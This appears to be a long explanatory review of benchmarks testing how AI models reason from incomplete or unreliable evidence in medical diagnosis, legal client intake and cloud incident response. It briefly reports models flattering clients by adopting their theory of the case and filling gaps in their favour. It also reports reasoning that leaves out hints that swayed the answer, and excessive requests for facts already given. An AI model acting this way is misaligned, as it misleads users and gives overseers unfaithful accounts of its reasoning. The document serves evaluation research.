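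The failure rate is the share of questions that a model didn't answer entirely correctly. According to HealthDay (2026), it was above 80% for lists of possible diagnoses in all 21 models and below 40% for final diagnoses. The rates for ordering tests and managing treatment fell in between.

A list passed only if it contained every diagnosis in the manual's answer key and no incorrect option. This rule penalizes long answers much more than a single diagnosis. If a model judges each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list wrong 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶). With partial credit, the models' accuracy on lists was around 75%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD.

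Lists of possible diagnoses were still the weakest stage in a regression that adjusts for differences between questions. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on final diagnoses than on lists. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the systems see more facts before giving a final diagnosis.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate can't establish this, because a list fails whether it leaves out a disease or includes one too many. Separate counts of omissions and additions would show whether the conclusion is right. The study also had no clinicians for comparison, so we don't know how many doctors would have passed, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, models received the next stage's facts even after failing, so a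 bad list had no consequences. If they had been choosing their own tests, leaving out a diagnosis could have led them to skip the test that would have found it.

Models look much better under a more lenient rule. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. One of the study's measures, on 143 cases from the *New England Journal*, was whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. A model can do well on that measure and fail Rao's, because it may name the right disease among several that don't belong.

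### How far one finding should move a belief

A list shows which explanations a model considers, but not how new evidence changes their probabilities. Medical educators test this with the script concordance format, which *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes for examiners. The examinee reads a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. In the earlier invented example, a normal scan makes cause A less likely, so a good answer would be negative.

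In 2025, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten datasets for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents because of overconfidence. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), even models built for reasoning scored much lower on these questions than on multiple-choice exams.

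Those questions concern one hypothesis at a time, but *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to several. An emergency physician wrote 194 cases, each with three to five candidate diagnoses, from real hospital notes. After every new finding, the model rates how the likelihood of each diagnosis has changed and ranks all the diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

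In the table, agreement on updates is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a near miss less than a reversal. "All at once" is the share of correct diagnoses when the model received all the evidence in one prompt.

| Model | Agreement on updates | Correct, all at once (%) | Correct, in steps (%) | Ratings match rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 58.8 | 65.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
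| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 87.4 |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 91.8 |

Physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. The two physicians' final rankings had a correlation of 0.77, while the models' correlation with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. Reasoning at length before replying made no difference to GPT-5.2's performance and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly worse at ranking diagnoses.

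Seven of the eight models scored higher when the evidence arrived in steps than when they received it all at once, so their full-sequential gap is negative. The most likely reason is that the stepwise prompt makes the model reconsider every candidate after every finding, whereas the single prompt asks only for a diagnosis. With 194 cases, the smaller differences, such as the two points for each version of Claude, could easily be due to chance. But the result is evidence against the paper's suggestion that early errors accumulate and make later answers worse.

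When Mehandru and colleagues supplied a physician's explanation of each finding, agreement on updates rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. They interpret this as a sign that the models lack structure rather than knowledge. However, some explanations nearly reveal the answer, such as one in which the physician states that a finding makes pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis.

This kind of test also supplies the rival diagnoses, so it can show that a model weighs them reasonably well, but not that the model would have thought of them itself. A model that agrees with the expert panel can still be wrong, because experts can share a mistake.

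The size of a revision can be informative even without a panel. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models whose confidence shifted more in either direction as they gathered information tended to gain more in diagnostic accuracy. This may only be because useful findings both shift confidence and improve the answer.

### The same findings in a different order

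In an order-swap test, the tester would give a model the same findings in two different orders and compare its final probabilities. These should match if the order carries no information. The tester would also need to run each order several times, since a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same.

Little published work has measured how much the order of findings alone changes a language model's final belief. Laban and colleagues shuffled their shards only within a single prompt, as a quality check. Fang and colleagues moved laboratory results to different turns, but compared first answers, which may come before the model has seen everything. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) note in *Martingale Score* that earlier research found models sensitive to the order of worked examples in a prompt, but such examples teach a task and aren't evidence about a case.

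### Revisions that the first opinion predicts

He and colleagues' own experiment tests the rule that nobody should be able to predict, on average, which way a good reasoner's belief will move. They record a model's belief b at the start of its reasoning and again at the end, then fit a line through many questions:

b(end) − b(start) = M × b(start) + constant

M is the Martingale Score, which is zero for an ideal reasoner. When M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so reasoning entrenches the first opinion. If M is 0.10 and two beliefs start 50 percentage points apart, reasoning widens the gap by 5 points on average.

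The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model ran with three prompts. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. Oddly, the three exceptions all came from the prompt that told models to stick to their first view. The prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference to M, which averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt.

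GPT-4o inferred the models' beliefs from their writing, so a model that opened cautiously and concluded firmly could get a positive M without changing its mind. This is less likely to be the whole explanation for two reasons. Random errors in reading the starting belief would lower M. In forecasting, higher M scores also went with worse predictions, whereas a model that had only started too cautiously should have become more accurate as it grew more confident.

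The experiment measures what happens when a model thinks for longer, not when a new fact arrives. To use the score in a sequential test, a tester could ask the model for probabilities before and after each shard. But even a good reasoner would get a negative M on cases picked for their misleading openings.

### Looking for evidence against the favourite

A model that chooses its own evidence can keep a wrong idea, even if it reads every result correctly, by never running a test that would refute it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem in people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "add two each time" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the suspected rule, would also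 have gotten a "yes" and exposed the error.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 80 games of this kind. Three of the models played both with and without extended reasoning. The model alternates between stating a guess and testing a triple for up to 45 rounds, and it succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. The table shows some of the results, and the results when models were prompted to pick a property of the last triple and try its opposite.

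| Model | Solved (%) | Contradicting tests per fitting test | Solved when told to try opposites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0.35 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 0.50 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 41 | 0.14 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B, extended reasoning | 50 | 0.36 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 73 | 0.66 | 78 |

Every model mostly ran tests that fitted its guess. Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B's tests more one-sided but still raised its success rate, so it must have helped in some way other than balancing the tests, perhaps by producing better guesses.

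The paper's summary reports that prompts borrowed from human psychology raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six setups with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the average was about 19%. The instruction to try opposites raised that average to 25%, while the prompt asking for two complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

A triple that fits the current guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because the triple can then get a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their hidden rules are generally broad. In medicine, a scan that should be abnormal if the favourite diagnosis is right can be an excellent way to refute that diagnosis. A better measure for medical tests would therefore be whether the leading explanations predict different results.

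In a task where the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine, models that ran more contradicting tests again tended to succeed more often. The instruction to try opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate with extended reasoning from 57% to 86%.

### When repeated runs converge

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, may settle on an interpretation without stating it. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answer 100 questions that require searching for documents, ten times each, and compared the hidden states at the fourth step. They call similarity in these states across runs representational commitment.

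When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step four, they varied less in length (correlation −0.35). The correlation was stronger in another model, Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65), and on a second set of questions (−0.83). With only three partial runs per question, a monitor could distinguish a question with variable runs from one with stable runs 81% of the time, though this figure apparently applies only to the most and least variable fifths of questions.

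Similarity in the retrieved text explains much of this. Runs that had retrieved similar text also behaved alike, and this similarity was a better predictor (−0.63) than the hidden states. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added no significant predictive power. Good reasoners who read the same documents should converge too. On hard questions, where early commitment would matter most, the correlation was −0.02.

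The measure also can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

The June abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* described agents that settle on one reading and spend the rest of the run defending it. The revised paper words this more cautiously, because no agent in the experiments was seen rejecting evidence that should have changed its course. A tester could look for this directly by inserting a contradictory document after step four and checking whether runs that have converged change direction less often than the others.

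Mehta and Datta also told some agents, partway through a run, to commit to a strategy. These agents' runs varied 28% less than those of agents given neutral text of the same length, but not significantly less than those of ordinary agents. Accuracy didn't improve. Mehta and Datta advise against such a prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

### An answer that comes before the reasoning

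Similar questions arise within a single chain of reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (May 2026), Gai, Zeng and colleagues cut off models' written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer at each. If the answers match the final one more often as more of the reasoning is included, the reasoning seems to be contributing. If they match from the beginning, they call this premature confidence.

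A separate model, o3-mini, then counted logical flaws in the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Question set | Flaws per answer, premature confidence | Flaws per answer, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The paper emphasises the 2.8-fold difference on common-sense questions, but on two of the other sets the difference is only about 10%. The pattern also appears among correct common-sense answers, so bad reasoning behind wrong answers doesn't fully explain it. With a slightly different cut-off, 12.5% of the prematurely confident correct answers contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other correct answers.

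The flaw counts depend on o3-mini's judgment, and the paper's main example gives reason to treat them with caution. In it, the model must pick the idea that James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might *not* like. The model writes that he would probably favour a "control model" and answers "manual". Gai and colleagues say this answer contradicts the model's reasoning. But if James would favour the control model, picking a different option is consistent with the question.

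Confidence at the start isn't necessarily a fault either. Because all the facts are in the prompt, a model may recognise an easy answer at once and then write a careless justification for it. Gai and colleagues argue that the remaining text can't affect an already fixed answer, but their probes show only that the text didn't change it. Inserting a correct counterargument halfway through would test whether stronger contrary reasoning could.

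### Whether a written list drives the answer

Several of these tests treat what a model writes as a record of what it is considering. In *ER-Reason*, the ratings agreed with the rankings 87 to 100% of the time, but the model wrote both, so their agreement can't show that either one determined the diagnosis. Medical rubrics don't test this either. R-IDEA, a rubric for clinical notes, measures how well a note sets out its reasoning, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that it doesn't assess whether the explanation led to the answer.

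Gai and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. They added misleading hints to competition mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 15.2% of the time. Training against premature confidence raised this to 22.2%. These low rates probably overstate how often the reasoning left out an influence, since some of the unmentioned hints may not have affected the answer.

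Altering the list is a better way to test whether the model uses it than reading it. A tester could delete the second diagnosis or swap the top two, let the model continue, and see whether its next question changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using the list. The result will depend on the harness. In Microsoft's panel, the doctor role that chooses tests works from the ranked list, so the list can affect what happens next even if it poorly describes how the model arrived at it.

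A list of explanations can also lose its uncertainty as it passes from one step to the next. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarised or revised 1,200 clinical documents and turned roughly two in five of the uncertain statements they kept into definite ones. An agent that condenses its own notes could likewise turn a possible diagnosis into an established one without any new finding.

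## Legal intake, where clients omit and misread facts

Someone who asks a lawyer for help is a less reliable source than the gatekeeper in a medical test, who has the case file and reports each finding accurately. They know what happened to them, but often not which parts matter legally, and they may misunderstand their own case. Intake is the first interview, in which lawyers find out what the problem is and who can help. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a client who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. After enough questions, her lawyer learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

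Most legal benchmarks skip intake. They give a model facts that lawyers have already selected and put in order, as Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Yet about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that US state courts receive each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In a survey, federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin therefore treat benchmark scores as an upper bound on how well a model would serve these people.

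### What laypeople leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much laypeople omit. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law students, read the facts of a Chinese civil case for two minutes. With the text hidden, they wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Each participant did this for 50 cases, and each case depended on two disputed points.

The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the laypeople conveyed 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for the law students. Laypeople left out at least one of the two key details in 44% of their messages, and law students did so in 21%. Real plaintiffs have lived through their cases and would forget less, but they also leave out facts that embarrass them or hurt their claims, which these participants had no reason to do. The omission rate among real plaintiffs could therefore be higher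 or lower.

The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to three models, and a fourth model sorted the replies. The table shows the percentage of each kind.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that facts are missing | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| General advice that covers the different possibilities | 31.7 | 34.7 | 27.4 |
| General advice that ignores the gap | 19.7 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
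| Predicts the verdict | 41.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

The models' replies rarely mentioned that facts were missing, but some gave advice that covered the different possibilities. Counting both kinds, 32 to 41% of replies allowed for the missing facts.

A direct prediction can do harm. In one message, a farmer describes a feud with a neighbour that ended in police mediation and a signed document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field. Kimi K2.5 replied that the farmer could certainly sue. It did not ask what the document said, though the document might have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

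### Predicting the verdict with and without the missing facts

For the main benchmark, Zhang, Li and colleagues generated two consultations from each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without the facts the dispute depended on. Legal experts corrected both versions, which have the same number of turns. The benchmark has three tasks: recognising whether a consultation is complete, asking for a missing fact, and predicting whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim.

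The prompt for the first task told models to predict the verdict if the facts sufficed and otherwise to ask one question. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but also asked for more facts in 39% of the complete ones. The low rates in the pilot probably arose partly because nobody had told the models they could ask, though the comparison is rough because the pilot used other models and messages.

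In the second task, the prompt states that a fact is missing. A model succeeds if at least one of its two questions is about the disputed point and is one the client could answer. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 74%. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised for law, was better overall than all five open general models at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones. But it asked a useful question in only 62% of cases, a lower rate than four of those five models. Huang and colleagues found a similar difference between how well models notice that facts are missing and how well they name them.

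In the third task, the models predicted verdicts from the incomplete consultation, from the same consultation after up to three rounds of questions to a simulated client, and from the complete consultation. The score is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises confusing "supported" with "dismissed" four times as heavily as an error of one category.

| Model | Incomplete, no questions | After questions | Complete |
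|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
| LawLLM-7B | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 |

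Asking questions raised the models' average kappa from 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 when they had the complete consultations. They therefore recovered only about a quarter of the score lost to missing facts, and remained 23.84% below their complete scores on average. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so this doesn't mean that they predicted 24% fewer verdicts correctly.

Lou and Shin fear that better legal reasoning will mostly help people who can supply well-prepared facts. In the table, the three models with the highest scores when the facts were complete also lost the most points when facts were missing. But two of them still had the highest scores on the incomplete consultations, so people with incomplete stories also benefit from better models, though less.

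### Good questions, bad questions and corrected answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues also had each of the three closed models write some questions that recovered the missing facts and others that avoided them, then predict the verdict from the finished dialogue. In a separate experiment, the models chose their own questions, but the client either gave a vague first answer or gave a wrong or incomplete one and corrected it in the next message.

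| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions avoid the missing facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Questions recover the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Own questions, vague first answer | 0.478 | 0.447 | 0.402 |
| Own questions, corrected first answer | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.388 |

Every model scored lower with useless questions than with no questions. Three rounds of irrelevant detail may have distracted the models or made the case look more complete than it was.

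Recovering the missing facts closed only part of the gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.518 with its own questions, 0.557 when the dialogue was certain to contain the missing facts, and 0.646 with the complete consultation. Missing facts accounted for less than a third of the gap between the first and last scores, and for only a slightly larger share with the other two models. The rest may come from the models giving too little weight to facts that emerge late. But the experts also added omitted facts to the complete consultations, so those versions may contain other helpful details. If so, the 23.84% figure overstates how much the models could gain by asking better questions.

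Asking questions lost most of its benefit when the client had to correct an answer instead of answering accurately the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from asking fell from 0.051 to 0.007. Part of this drop comes from the three-round limit, because a client who answers wrongly in the last round cannot correct the answer.

### A client with a theory of the case

LexPilot's ordinary client omits facts but doesn't misrepresent them. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems with simulated clients who misunderstand their own cases. It uses 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. Legal experts wrote each fact twice, as the client believes it and as the court recorded it. The simulated client is given only the client's version, while the models that judge the result are given both. A case has 12 facts on average, and the court rejected, corrected or declined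 to accept the client's version of about 69% of them.

One client is a factory worker who accepted a settlement of 4,000 yuan on the day of leaving hospital. The worker believes the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. According to the court record, the employer had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before, without the worker's knowledge, and a later assessment found a lasting disability. The appeal court revoked the agreement as grossly unfair but rejected the argument that it was invalid. A good lawyer would have to obtain the dates and documents, then argue that the agreement was grossly unfair instead of invalid.

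The tested model can send the client up to ten messages before it submits a legal memo. The prompt includes this limit and an instruction to treat the client's account as a belief, not as established truth. Three models from different companies judge the result, but a judge is excluded if its company also made the tested model.

| Model | Facts covered | Listed questions asked | Facts handled correctly | Legal issues addressed | Claims supported |
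|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

A fact counts as covered if the memo discusses its topic at all, and as handled correctly only if the memo also agrees with the court record. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, covered 84% of the facts and handled 58% correctly, so its memos conflicted with the record on about a quarter of all the facts. Its headline score for legal reasoning, 0.562, is the average of its scores for handling facts correctly and addressing legal issues.

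Models can thus collect facts without testing them. Legal experts listed questions for each case, including checks on documents, dates and proof, and GPT-5.5 asked only 58% of these questions. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks, similarly reports that in 183 low-scoring answers from its consultation task, models often failed to seek evidence to corroborate key facts.

DLawBench doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor interviewing, because no model received the court's facts directly. Some failures may come from gaps in legal knowledge and would remain even if the model had all the facts.

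### Following the client's theory

In one DLawBench case, the client says their employer underpaid their year-end bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. The decisive issue is whether the employer owed the bonus at all. A lawyer would need to find out whether a contract or written policy promised it, whether the amount depended on job title, and whether a related company that later employed the client was legally separate.

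Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the employment contract, the bonus rules, the change of job and the salary records, then wrote its memo with two turns left. The memo covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it handled 10% of the facts correctly and addressed none of the listed legal issues. It accepted that the client was entitled to a deputy manager's pay, treated the case as a dispute over unpaid wages, and took a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged the debt. It also discussed filing deadlines at length, though meeting them wouldn't help a client who had no right to the bonus.

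This memo would have scored full marks on a test that checks only for invented facts. Kimi K2.6 made a more visible error in another case, in which a reluctant client wanted to sue over an online post alleging child abuse. The client avoided questions about whether the photograph was masked and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. In its memo, the model filled these gaps in the client's favour, treating the child as identifiable and the allegation as false.

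Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe such errors as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want. That is plausible, especially since the prompt warned against accepting the client's account. But they chose both cases as illustrations and don't report how often models adopt a client's theory. The bonus memo would also have looked the same if the model had lacked the information that an employer can have discretion over a bonus. A tester could distinguish these explanations by presenting the same facts through a client with no theory, or through the employer.

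### Clients who hold back

Each model interviews every client in four styles, which change how the client talks but not the underlying facts:

- **Cooperative** clients are organised and provide what the lawyer asks for.
- **Dependent** clients are anxious and hesitant, wander off the subject and look to the lawyer for direction.
- **Withdrawn** clients distrust the lawyer, give very short answers and dodge sensitive questions.
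- **Adversarial** clients are blunt and push back when the lawyer questions their account.

Models gathered fewer facts and produced worse legal analysis with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients lowered performance much less, probably because someone who argues with a lawyer still reveals a lot. A test with only cooperative clients would therefore overstate how well models perform.

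Zhang, Shi and colleagues call it a paradox that models do worst when clients most need guidance. But some of this drop is unavoidable. The simulated client replies in only two or three short sentences, so even an excellent interviewer would learn less from ten evasive replies than from ten open ones. The test includes no human lawyers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to the models.

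The researchers tested whether people could recognise the styles. Annotators with legal backgrounds matched four excerpts from the same case to the styles and were right 96.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that the styles are distinct, but not that real clients behave this way or that the simulated clients keep to their facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues did test whether LexPilot's client keeps to its facts. It answered 94.4% of direct questions correctly and sufficiently, and when they removed the relevant fact from its instructions, it replied that it did not know in 93.1% of cases.

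Legal experts also checked DLawBench's judges on 422 decisions about whether a model had asked a listed question or addressed a listed issue. The judges agreed with the experts' majority view 95.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The experts didn't check the judges' scores for facts, which the comparison between facts covered and facts handled correctly relies on.

### What a verdict can establish

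A verdict gives the tester an answer from outside the test, reached after a court has examined the evidence. It establishes how the court ruled on a claim, but it is weaker evidence of what actually happened or of what a lawyer should have advised at the first meeting.

Courts decide on what the parties can prove, so a court may decline to accept a client's account that is true but poorly documented. DLawBench's scoring allows for this by letting a memo pass if it treats such an account as unproven. A verdict may also depend on evidence from the other side that the client has never seen.

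Courts can also disagree, as in the factory worker's case, where the first court considered the settlement voluntary and the appeal court revoked it. LexPilot uses only first-instance judgments, so higher courts may have overturned some of its "correct" answers. Even with the complete consultation, the best model tested scored only 0.646. Without scores from human lawyers, it is unclear how predictable these verdicts are.

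The DLawBench annotators chose clients whose positions the court had at least partly rejected. A model that doubted every client would therefore do better on this test than in a law office where many clients are right. The facts on which client and court agree reduce this advantage, but a fairer test would include clients whose whole account the court accepted.

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) instead had practising lawyers decide which facts an answer requires. It has 58 US legal queries and 144 versions with important facts missing. Across ten frontier models, the median recall of the missing elements was 44%. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly, which matches the excessive questioning in LexPilot. This approach doesn't depend on how one court ruled, but it requires lawyers to agree on which facts matter.

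### Questions for real applicants

Legal services already use models for intake. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes a pilot with four legal aid programmes in Missouri, where applicants with housing problems could wait for hours on the phone. The system tells people how likely they are to qualify before they join the queue. According to Stanford Law School, it asks fixed questions about matters such as income and location, then lets applicants describe the problem in their own words. A language model compares the description with the programme's rules and asks follow-up questions if it needs more information.

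Steenhuis (2025), in *That's So FETCH*, used 419 real queries to the Oregon State Bar's referral service, averaging 74 words each, to test a system that directs people to the right kind of lawyer. The system, which combines several inexpensive models with older methods, scored 97.37% when it could suggest two categories. About 300 of the queries had labels for only 15 broad areas of law, so the score mostly reflects whether the system found the right area. People's first descriptions usually contain enough information for that, even if not enough to predict a verdict.

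Steenhuis examined the system's follow-up questions on only three queries and didn't measure whether faster referral led to better outcomes. Steenhuis and Harvey then studied the questions in more detail. Seven employees of the Oregon State Bar tried an early version and complained about legal jargon, duplicate questions, and questions that applicants had already answered.

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios to measure whether questions improved referrals. Each scenario had a hidden fact that should change the category. In one, a person has hurt their knee, which suggests a personal injury claim. The hidden fact is that they were stocking shelves at work when it happened, which makes it a workers' compensation claim. The system learned the hidden fact only if it asked a question that the fact answered.

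Inexpensive models classified problems well but generated poor questions, and better prompts alone didn't fix this. When the researchers added GPT-5, the questions drew out relevant facts and made the classification more accurate. A model's ratings of the questions also differed from human experts' ratings, so testers should check automatic ratings of question quality before relying on them.

The system uncovered facts unevenly across areas, including domestic violence. One scenario begins with a person who wants to separate from their partner after disagreements, and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off their access to money. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest a dedicated set of screening questions for such areas. A safety question can be worth asking every applicant even if the answer is nearly always no, because missing a case of abuse does far more harm than asking one unnecessary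 question.

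## Incident response, where evidence comes from tools

When an online service fails, the engineer on call gets an alert describing a symptom and must find the cause. The evidence comes from tools that return logs (records of events), metrics (measurements such as response times), configuration files and lists of recent changes. Although the results are not slanted toward one explanation, as a legal client's account may be, a query can fail, search the wrong place or return thousands of irrelevant lines.

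### From a failed payment to its cause

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such failures, describes one on TrainTicket, a demonstration booking site made of 41 small services. The alert reports only that payments are failing. The fault could lie in the payment service, in another service it depends on, in the network or in a database. An investigator can look up what the payment service depends on, find the order service, and read its logs, which show that nothing can be saved because the database is in read-only mode.

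This result changes the probability of every candidate cause. A network fault becomes much less likely, because the request reached the database and got a reply. The fault is in a database that the order service shares with other services, but the order service looks like the cause because the errors appear in its logs. Some models mistook the service that reported such an error for the cause.

Suppose the request for the order service's logs had timed out. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a diagnostic system at Meta, warns against treating a failed query like this as evidence that there were no errors. An empty result counts against a cause only if the query succeeded, had the necessary permissions, and covered the right component and period. If a timeout is equally likely whether or not the logs contain errors, then by Bayes' rule it does not change any of the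 probabilities.

A change made just before a failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an engineer updated the payment service ten minutes before the alert. If a recent change caused the failure, the record will certainly contain one. But if engineers change something nearby in half of all ten-minute periods, the record will contain a recent change half the time even when no change is to blame. Finding one therefore only doubles the odds that a change caused the failure, raising the probability from 20% to 33%, for example. Reversing the change is a better test. Ghosh and colleagues point out that if the service stays broken, the change probably wasn't the only cause.

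### Replaying the same fault

In a live test, the same fault can do more damage in one run than in another, so two models may face different evidence. Cloud-OpsBench, first released in March 2026, avoids this with snapshots. The researchers caused 754 faults of 57 types in working copies of TrainTicket and a smaller online shop, and confirmed that each produced the intended failure. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on each broken system and stored the replies, an average of 599 per case for the shop and 1,708 for TrainTicket. The model chooses its own queries, but the same query always returns the same reply.

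A query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result. A model could take the empty result as evidence that there was nothing to find, when nobody had recorded the answer. Testers could show how much this matters by reporting how often models make such queries.

Each case also lists the facts that establish the cause, three on average, and the queries that reveal each fact. In one case, the running copies of the shop's currency service receive no traffic because the service's settings send traffic only to copies labelled "production", and the running ones lack that label. The model can check the settings and the labels in either order, or read one file that shows both. A separate score measures whether the model established the symptom before investigating its cause.

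The table shows eight of the 11 models, with figures from a later revision of the paper. A diagnosis is correct if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. All figures are percentages of cases.

| Model | Shop: correct | Shop: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 65 | 53 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 63 | 51 |
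| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 64 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 68 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 62 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59 | 44 | 64 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 55 | 25 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 19 | 26 | 26 |

Across all 11 models, average accuracy was 59% on the shop and 49% on TrainTicket. None of the models is among the strongest available today. The hardest TrainTicket faults are slowdowns in which every component can look healthy. The best model solved 29% of these, and GPT-5 solved none, though it solved almost nine in ten of the others.

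### Right answers without complete evidence

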